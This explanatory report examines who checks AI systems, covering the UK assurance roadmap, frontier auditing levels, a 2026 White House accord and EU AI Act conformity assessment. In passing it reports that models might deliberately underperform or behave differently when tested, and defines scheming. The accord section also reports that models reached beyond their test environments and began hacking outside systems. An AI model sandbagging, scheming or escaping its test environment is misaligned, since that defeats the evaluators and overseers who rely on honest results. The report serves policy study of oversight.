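# Who checks AI systems: the competence, resources and powers of assurers

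## What AI assurance is and what an assurer may be allowed to do

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an artificial intelligence system, and the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements, and of reporting the result to someone who relies on it. The report may go to an employer choosing recruitment software, an insurer, a regulator or the developer's own board. An assurer is whoever does the checking, such as a consultancy, a testing laboratory or a government institute. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) splits the work into three steps. The assurer measures how a system behaves, evaluates its risks and effects, often against an agreed benchmark, and communicates the result. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's AI assurance industry has more than 520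 companies and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, although firms independent of the developer make up only a small part of it.

### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so those who agree on the need for an audit may expect quite different things from it.

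An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. For example, a tester might run several thousand old job applications through a screening tool and count whom it rejects, or set a language model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit is a systematic check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, normally by an outsider, and it ends in a conclusion. Its evidence includes evaluation results, documents, interviews and records of who decided what. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for this wider kind of check on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", which means judging the whole from a test of one part. For example, a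 model might do well on every test even though the company stores it where a thief could copy it.

Standard-setters use the term "conformity assessment". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines it as any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, including testing, auditing and certification. EU product law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, a service or a management system meets the requirements. A company's statement about its own product is called a declaration in the standard.

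The same standard separates verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assurer can verify the claim that a model refused 98% of the test requests, but the claim that the model will be safe once millions of people use it is a forecast, and an assurer can only say how well the evidence supports it.

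Assurers need requirements to check AI systems against. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Before a bias audit, somebody has to decide what counts as bias, how to measure it and how much is acceptable. Standards bodies are still writing many of these requirements for AI.

Papers differ in how they use "audit" and "assurance". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a rather punitive check of outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for a more constructive process that also looks at how people built the system and continues throughout its life. Brundage and colleagues would call much of this process auditing.

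### Who does the checking, and who checks them

Assurers differ in how close they are to the developer. A first party is the developer itself. ISO/IEC also count as first-party any consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the system, as a buyer does. ISO/IEC also put regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third party did not make the system and does not buy or use it. Writers on AI often define third parties less strictly. Kim and colleagues include anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include another department of the same company.

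Calling an assurer a "third party" does not establish how independent it is. Bogen suggests asking whether the developer controls which systems the assurer sees, what questions the assurer may ask, and whether anyone else learns the answers. A third party that has agreed to let the developer control all three is not very independent.

Assurers also need checking, usually through accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally finds that an assurer is competent and impartial for a defined task. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against the standard ISO/IEC 17011, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, a notice from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

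This chain barely covers AI so far. UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Such a certificate covers how a company manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still build a bad model. For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

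### Competence, resources and powers

Three questions decide what an assurer's verdict is worth and what follows from it.

A competent assurer needs knowledge, method and judgement. For its roadmap, the UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. All of them need to understand risks and their remedies, regulation and ethics, and the sector in which the system operates. Those who do technical assessments also need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Method means matching the test to the question. Bogen's example is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. An organiser looking for unforeseen harms wants a broad and varied group of testers with free rein, but a few specialists following a fixed protocol may be better at checking whether one particular safeguard holds.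 Assurers need judgement for questions that measurement can't settle, such as whether a measured disparity between groups is tolerable.

An assurer's resources are staff, time, money and access. Access can mean anything from reading some documents to inspecting the inner workings of a model. According to the roadmap, an assurer may need to see the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and the records of how the company governs it. Companies often withhold this material, some because they fear exposing trade secrets and some because they have never kept the records in a usable form.

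Intervention power is an assurer's authority to delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw a system, as distinct from reporting on it. Using this power well depends heavily on competence and resources. An assurer that can veto systems but has only two weeks for a review and no access to the training records is likely either to approve systems without proper scrutiny or to block them on weak evidence.

### A ladder of powers

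The powers an assurer might hold run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

1. Report privately. The assurer writes to the company, and the company decides what to do. If it disagrees, it can contest the facts (Brundage and colleagues would give every developer a structured chance to correct errors, though not to shape the conclusions). It can also put the report in a drawer.

2. Publish. Who decides depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. A developer that dislikes a finding may therefore be able to keep it out of sight. Where the assurer holds the right to publish, the developer can only answer in public.

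3. Notify a regulator. Here a rule can take the decision out of everyone's hands. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to carry out third-party conformity assessment, to tell a national authority whenever they refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate. The wording is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. The developer has no veto over the notice, but it can put its own side to the authority, which then decides whether to act.

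4. Refuse or withdraw a certificate. The certifier decides. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 44* sets out, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate, unless the developer puts things right by a deadline that the body sets. It must give reasons, and the developer must have a way to appeal. How much a refusal hurts depends on the surrounding law. If nobody may sell the product without a certificate, refusal amounts to a ban. If the certificate is voluntary, the developer loses a selling point and may try another certifier.

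5. Withhold consent at a hold point. A hold point is a stage that a project may not pass until a named body has agreed. The clearest model comes from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains how it works. The operator submits a safety justification, the regulator assesses it, and work on that stage waits for the answer. Disagreement does not lift the hold. To defy one that ONR has imposed under the powers in the site licence is an offence. ONR also uses lighter hold points that rest on the operator's own procedures and have no statutory force, and keeps the legal powers in reserve in case the operator ignores them.

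6. Order a suspension or recall. A public authority decides, usually about a system already on the market. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the AI Act's version. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, first has to find that the system breaks the rules. It must then require the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and if the developer fails to, the authority restricts or bans the system itself. The developer has the right to a hearing before the order, to the exact grounds for it and to information about legal remedies, under an EU article on the *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019). The AI Act extends the same rights to providers of general-purpose models, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* records.

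On the bottom three rungs, the developer can still release the system unless someone else intervenes. A certifier can block release only where the law requires a certificate. In these examples, public authorities hold the powers on the top two rungs. At a hold point, the developer must persuade the regulator before going ahead. With a recall, however, the regulator must establish a breach while the system stays in use, so the public, rather than the developer, bears the consequences of slow or inconclusive evidence.

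### A recruitment tool and a frontier model

The UK government uses an imaginary case to illustrate ordinary assurance. A growing company has built its own AI tool to sift job applicants and brings in a third-party auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which applicants get through. The auditor finds that the tool favours candidates who live in a certain area, which is a problem because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

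To do this, the auditor needs to know statistics and some discrimination and data protection law, and to have a sense of how recruiters work. They must have access to the applications and the tool's decisions on them. In the government's account, the auditor then recommends changes and helps the developers make them. This is useful, but an auditor who later certified the repaired tool would be assessing their own work.

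The case involves only the bottom rung of an assurer's powers. If the company had ignored the finding, the auditor could have published it, if the contract allowed, or taken it to a data protection regulator. A certifier could have withdrawn any certificate the company had bought. In the EU, once the AI Act's rules for such tools apply, a market surveillance authority could order the tool out of service. The obvious place for any hold point would be the day before launch, when the tool has not yet rejected anyone. A fault missed then would do real harm after launch, but the company could switch the tool off and reconsider the people it had rejected.

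If a frontier developer has just trained a new model and plans to release it in six weeks, the assurer has to judge whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether it pursues goals its makers did not intend, whether someone could steal it, and whether the company's managers would act on bad news. Brundage and colleagues doubt that every auditing organisation will have the full range of expertise, and suggest using subcontractors or forming consortia. They ask for access that includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Most outside evaluators today get only "black-box" access, which means they send the model questions and read its replies. Such access is a weak basis for assessing a system that, Brundage and colleagues warn, might deliberately underperform when someone tests it.

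Even at the lowest level, assurance can do some good. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A certificate would count for less than in older industries because the standards behind it are immature. Timing is a harder problem, because developers can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it (internal deployment). Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches outside customers. A model can also be stolen as soon as it exists, and no authority can recall a stolen copy.

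A hold point at release suits the recruitment tool well but may therefore come too late for the frontier model. For that model, it would probably have to come before the first internal use, or even before a large training run. Nuclear regulation has a precedent for this. ONR sometimes places hold points on construction, when there may be no immediate radiological hazard on the site, because decisions made then can rule out safer options later.

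European and international policy contains four broad positions on who should hold which of these powers. The first is that assurers should provide information and leave decisions to developers, customers and regulators. The second is that a system should have a certificate before it is sold, in some cases from a notified body. The third is that public bodies should evaluate systems themselves and intervene where they find danger. The fourth is that government should license private verifiers to check developers, but keep the power to stop a system.

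## The view that assurers should inform and others decide

On this view an assurer may report, and perhaps publish, but may not block. Customers, boards, insurers and regulators decide what to do about the findings. British policy follows this division of labour, and so does the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

### Why stop at reporting

The first argument for this view is that a developer should answer for what its system does, because it picks the training data, sets the safeguards and earns the money. If an outside body had to approve every release, the developer could point to the approval when something went wrong, and its staff might come to treat passing the review as the goal. Internal teams also have a deep knowledge of their own systems that outsiders can add to but can't replace, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier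 developers, points out.

Assurance is also a young field. The UK government acknowledges in its roadmap that the quality of British assurers' services is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously, and that their results are hard to compare because the tests have no technical standards. Even a small change in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score. With so few settled methods, assurers would probably make many mistakes. A developer can reply to a mistaken report and another tester can repeat the work, but a mistaken veto keeps the product off the market while this happens.

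The people who use the results also want different things from them. A hospital and an advertising agency might buy the same language model, and an error rate that rules it out for the hospital may hardly matter to the agency. An assurer's veto would bind both buyers, while a good report lets each decide for itself. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from Britain's technology trade association, investors now require assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. The association gives no figures for these claims, and it has an interest in a growing market.

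Engineers might also speak more candidly to an assurer who can't stop their launch. But such an assurer has less leverage when an engineer would prefer not to answer.

If assurers' methods are too immature and unreliable to justify a veto, buyers can't safely rely on them either. A wrongly reassuring report may do more damage than a wrongly alarming one, because nobody has a reason to re-examine the system. Anyone who thinks assurers should only inform therefore needs a plan for improving their reports.

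### Britain's plan for better assurers

The UK government published such a plan, its roadmap, in September 2025. The plan concerns the quality of assurers and gives them no new power over the systems they check. The government left out the certification of AI products. It considered three ways of raising quality: approving the person who does the checking, the method they use, or the firm they work for.

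Professionalisation gives individual assurers a recognised credential, through either certification or registration. For professional certification, someone studies a subject and earns a certificate, and the government can require that accredited trainers do the teaching. For professional registration, an authority assesses someone's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as happens in teaching, dentistry and law. The government's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which drew up a set of specialisms and a common standard of competence for a profession that had lacked one. If AI assurance were professionalised, a firm could show customers that its staff hold a recognised qualification, and a data scientist who wanted to become an auditor would know what to study. But someone would first have to build the courses and decide where AI assurance ends and data science,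 cybersecurity or privacy work begins.

Process certification applies to a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already offers a testing service for algorithms and datasets that uses an international standard for measuring bias. If auditors could earn a certificate for following that standard, customers would have some assurance that two certified auditors had measured bias in much the same way.

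The government found several reasons to wait. Such certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, the process takes six months to a year on average, and a 2021 survey found that many firms did not take part because of the cost. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, which makes it hard to say what the certificate should cover. Best practice is still changing too, so a certificate issued now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and discourage a firm from switching to a better method.

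Accreditation, which UKAS would grant, covers the whole firm. It could help firms win work abroad as well as at home, because it rests on international standards. But few of those standards deal with AI yet, and assurers' services vary so much that one set of requirements would be hard to write. The government thinks the most feasible step for now may be to certify a firm's management system, which would show that the firm runs its business consistently.

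The government began with professionalisation because it judged the market too immature for process certification or accreditation to do much good. Demand for it was also growing, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. But the government thought it premature to set up a regulated professional body. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from their clients. Individuals would be certified later, probably starting with auditors, whose part of the market is more mature than the rest. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of assuring highly capable systems.

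The consortium, chaired by BCS, launched in June 2026. The founding members listed in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI. An industry advisory group, led by techUK, works alongside them. According to techUK's *One year on*, work on the code, the skills framework and the information map was under way a year after the roadmap. Registration is still some way off. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, its chief executive, Sharron Gunn, describes "world-class registrations and certifications" as the ultimate aim. BCS has an interest in the outcome, because it could end up running the scheme it asked for. By its own account its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap, and it already has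 experience of certifying IT professionals.

If the plan works, British auditors will know better what to look for. This would help with a system like the recruitment tool, where a competent bias audit can settle many questions but there is a real danger of an incompetent one. Registration could also make auditors more willing to refuse when a client wants a finding softened, since they could lose a professional title. A voluntary code has much less force, and auditors can't be struck off until a register exists. Nor does an auditor's qualification oblige the client to open its files or act on the findings. The government hopes to improve access to files through guidelines on information sharing, and says it will explore ways to put them into practice, but it leaves the client to decide how to respond to the findings.

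### What frontier developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum has described how its member companies use outside assessors in their safety frameworks. In these frameworks, a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains what it will do if a model crosses one. The company's own staff test the model, for instance to see whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can confirm this work, make it more robust, or supplement it.

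Confirmation means checking the company's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, which is most useful when the result was surprising or the model scored just below a threshold. Rerunning a test can expose scoring errors, but it takes time and computing power, and the results may differ by chance. An assessor may also check whether a test measures what it should. A model that does well at "capture the flag" contests, in which players hunt for planted security flaws, may be good at puzzles without being much use in a real attack. Or the assessor may check the company's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that release is safe, for faults such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. The Forum concedes that this kind of review relies on documents, which describe the safeguards as designed and may not reflect how they work under stress.

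Robustness means examining the same safety question with different methods, chosen by the assessor. METR, a research organisation, has its own sets of tasks for measuring whether a model can carry out AI research on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its makers didn't give it. Other testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. When several outsiders reach the developer's conclusion by different methods, the evidence is much stronger than if the developer had run its own test again. Assessors need more hands-on access for this work, and a version of the model with less safety training may help them see its underlying capabilities.

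Supplementation means lending a developer expertise or staff that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own use. This work is valuable, but anyone who does it under the developer's control counts as a first party. A developer that listed such work among its external assessments would make the scrutiny look more independent than it was.

Whatever the assessor's function, the developer makes the decisions. It chooses when to bring assessors in and how much to show them, and it receives recommendations that, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, can "meaningfully inform developer decision-making". The Forum says the field has yet to develop protocols for sharing findings. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to improve its tests, but it does less for customers and the public, who may never see what the assessor found.

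### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want more people to learn what outside auditors find. They don't think developers can earn justified trust just by publishing more about themselves, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor would see the confidential material and tell everyone else how far to believe the company. Readers would then need to know how thorough the audit was, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving the auditor a corresponding degree of access. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards prevent customers from using a model for cyberattacks.

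AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mainly examines the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. In the example, the auditor could attack the safeguards and report how often they held, but would largely have to take the company's word that customers get the same version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

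At AAL-2 the auditor looks at the company as well as the system, needs more access to non-public information, and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor of the cyberattack safeguards might check the company's claims against its internal records and ask whether employees use a version of the model without the safeguards. Readers could then have some confidence in conclusions about the company's overall risks, though the auditor would still have to take some things on trust. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon.

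At AAL-3 the auditor would make fewer assumptions and cover the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. The auditor would need still deeper access to establish independently much of what the company simply states at lower levels. A reader could then rely on the findings even while doubting some of the company's account.

AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out any material deception by the company. In the example, that might mean establishing that the records were genuine and that the company wasn't running an undisclosed model elsewhere. A government that distrusted the company entirely could still believe the result.

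Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and call for research and early pilots. Any frontier audit today therefore depends partly on the audited company's honesty, which limits what a buyer can conclude from a good report. It would also limit the effectiveness of a veto, since a company willing to deceive its auditor could do so to get past a hold point.

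A report can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Under the paper's proposals, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Someone who bought a system based on a report could then tell whether the report still applied.

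Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the consequences for a developer would come mostly from the people who read the report if an audit found problems. The auditor would set out conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard form. The board and executives would get the full text, as would regulators in some cases, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. None of the paper's eight design principles lets the auditor delay a release. The proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but that would not penalize the developer. Pressure on developers would come from government purchasing and insurance.

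### The White House accord

The United States adopted a looser version of this approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The signing followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

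The accord has four layers. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (how far a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains much of the wording, including the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories accept that writing these steps into law may eventually make sense.

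*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation by the industry with the government's blessing. Those present disagreed about how much it settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place among them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have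 the board committee meet by then to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the controls the auditor will check. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be assessing their own work. Because the standards are internal, an auditor might also truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do very little.

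The accord leaves the auditor's competence undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't settle who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Desai's view the work takes two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire either. The December announcement adds to the ambiguity by mentioning an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models rather than checking the company's controls. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the published terms do contain the gap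 Desai describes.

The reporting line is clearer. The auditor's findings go to the independent board committee, which is better than leaving them with the managers who run the controls. But the published terms give no regulator, customer or member of the public a right to see the findings, and don't settle whether the managers or the committee will choose the auditor.

The accord gives the auditor no power beyond reporting. The committee has to ensure that the company remedies the issues identified, but the accord provides no way to resolve a disagreement about whether something is an issue. Desai criticizes the accord and wants much tougher auditors, but would still leave the final decision to the developer. If an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model and the developer disputes the finding or pushes for a narrower scope, Desai argues, the evaluator should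 stand by the evidence and explain the risk clearly. The developer then decides whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release.

### When the developer ignores the report

The main objection to all of these schemes is that a developer may read a bad report and carry on anyway. On the day of the White House signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might have found an independent auditor's report to the board harder to dismiss, but an auditor who can only report has no more authority over a release date than the employees who gave those warnings. A delay costs the company money at once, while much of the harm from going ahead may come later and fall on other people. A developer can also keep a report confidential, or avoid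 a bad one by agreeing a scope that leaves out the likely problems.

One reply is to publish the findings, since a developer can't easily suppress what its customers have read. A standard format like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would also help readers notice when an audit had skipped something important, such as internal deployment. But some details have to stay secret, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. If the developer has the final say over what to cut, it may remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones.

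Publication also works only if readers respond, and they may have little reason to. Basu cites a Reuters account of Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. An investor could believe both statements and still buy the shares, because shareholders would receive the profits but bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

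Conditions on purchases have more force. A hospital can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier produces an audit at a stated level with no serious finding outstanding. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest for uses such as health and defence. Since most organisations buy AI instead of building it, techUK regards procurement as one of the most important points of control. But if a contract merely requires an audit, a supplier can comply by commissioning one and failing it. Buyers also need bargaining power, which a defence ministry probably has and a small school that wants the same chatbot as everyone else probably doesn't. Even a powerful buyer may care little about harm to others, such as the job applicants its recruitment tool rejects, and no buyer has a say over a model that the developer uses only in-house.

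Insurance could reach further, because an insurer can ask about everything a company does that might lead to a claim. Its own money is at stake, so it has a reason to read the audit and then charge more, demand changes or decline the business. This depends on the policy covering harm from AI. Insurers have asked governments about excluding such risks, and Brundage and colleagues want a quick answer either way. They also want governments to require any frontier company that sells to the state to carry explicit AI cover, which would give the insurer leverage over the developer.

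This could work well for harms that happen often enough to price, such as mistakes by medical software. A catastrophe is a harder case because the insurer has no past claims from which to set a premium, and its loss is capped at the policy limit however much damage the model does. The developer would therefore learn very little from the premium about the risk that worries people most.

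## The view that a certificate should come before sale

A company can't sell pacemakers in the EU until a notified body has assessed them and issued a certificate. The AI Act extends this approach to some AI systems. The argument is that buyers can't protect themselves. Patients and most hospitals can't inspect the software that reads a scan, so if nobody competent checks it before sale, its faults will be discovered only when it is used on patients. A compulsory certificate also deals with developers that would ignore a bad report, because they can't lawfully sell the system without the certificate. The state doesn't need many inspectors, since private firms do the assessing and charge the companies they assess, while a public authority supervises the firms.

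The Act requires an outside certificate for far fewer systems than this argument would cover.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under the EU's AI Act, only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body but give their own views, trace how a system comes to be high-risk and what follows. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment or law enforcement. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Other systems are high-risk because they are a product such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, or help to keep such a product safe, but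 only if EU law already requires a third party to assess the product.

For most of the listed uses, the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) does the assessment alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a tool for sifting job applicants checks its own quality management and documentation. The recruitment tool in the British government's example could therefore go into use in the EU without any outsider checking it.

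Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or "common specifications", which the EU writes itself. If neither exists, or the provider has followed only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. It can choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The authority that approved a police force's facial recognition system might therefore later have to decide whether to order the force to stop using it.

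AI in products follows the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product, which often requires a notified body. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option for products containing AI if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The EU confirmed this in July 2026 in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment also took machinery out of this group. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the amendment, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

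Jacobs and colleagues found a gap that the amendment leaves open. Because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, any exemption from assessment in product law carries over into the AI Act. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices, including software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Such software is therefore exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements.

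A frontier model isn't on either list. Its developer needs no certificate to release it or to use it in-house, although a notified body may have to assess a high-risk product that someone builds on it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses, such as recruitment. Before it does, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more assessments.

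### How a firm becomes a notified body

Each member state must have a notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies. The state may be able to use its national accreditation body for this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024). A firm applies to the authority for designation and specifies which systems it is competent to assess.

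The July 2026 amendment lists codes for this purpose, covering the relevant product laws, the types of biometric system and the technology a system uses. A firm with codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images could assess software that reads scans, but it would need another code to assess a chatbot that diagnoses patients from their symptoms. The codes for the newest technologies are broad. A single code covers all generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and AI agents share a code with any other "emerging AI technologies".

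Britain chose to start with individual assurers, whereas the EU approves the firm. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires the firm to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The firm, its managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Under these rules, the auditor in the British example couldn't have certified the recruitment tool after helping to repair it.

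The firm must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It may subcontract, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff and specifies no qualifications, so each notifying authority has to decide what is sufficient, and authorities in different countries may well disagree.

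Under these rules, a notified body still has an interest in keeping its clients, because the provider chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess, an arrangement already criticised in medical devices after the breast implant scandal.

A notifying authority with good reason to doubt a notified body must investigate without delay and hear the body's side (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 36*). If the doubts prove justified, the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and can itself remove the designation if the member state fails to act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*). Without this second check, a provider could look for a lenient assessor in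 the country with the most relaxed authority.

### What a notified body can see and decide

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that recognises faces in a crowd, and no harmonised standard exists for it. The company sends a notified body its technical documentation and an account of how it manages quality when designing, testing and monitoring its systems. It must also declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one.

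The European Commission's *Annex VII* then gives the notified body rights that few assurers of AI have today. It gets full access to the data that the company used to train and test the system where its task requires this, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. For the face recognition system, it might check how well the data represents different ethnic groups and measure the error rate for each.

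The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and the law on trade secrets still applies. This restriction may do little harm for face recognition, since tests of the system's output reveal most of what matters. It would do more harm for a system that might behave differently when tested. A provider that doesn't want to give access can also always argue that some other means of checking remains.

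If the system meets the requirements, the notified body must issue the certificate. It can't withhold the certificate over a concern that the requirements don't cover. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the fault is in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again, which could cost far more than the assessment did.

The European Commission says a certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in products, and that the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. The notified body also audits the company periodically, can visit the premises where it develops its systems, and may test the certified system again. The company must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. If a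 system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset don't trigger a new assessment. A company that makes major unplanned changes every few weeks could need repeated reviews throughout the year.

The Act's article on certificates lets providers appeal but doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take, or whether a suspension stays in force in the meantime. An appeal to the original assessor's colleagues would be worth much less than one to an outside panel. The July 2026 amendment didn't change any of this, or the rules on independence, staffing and loss of designation.

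### How the procedure changes the skills required

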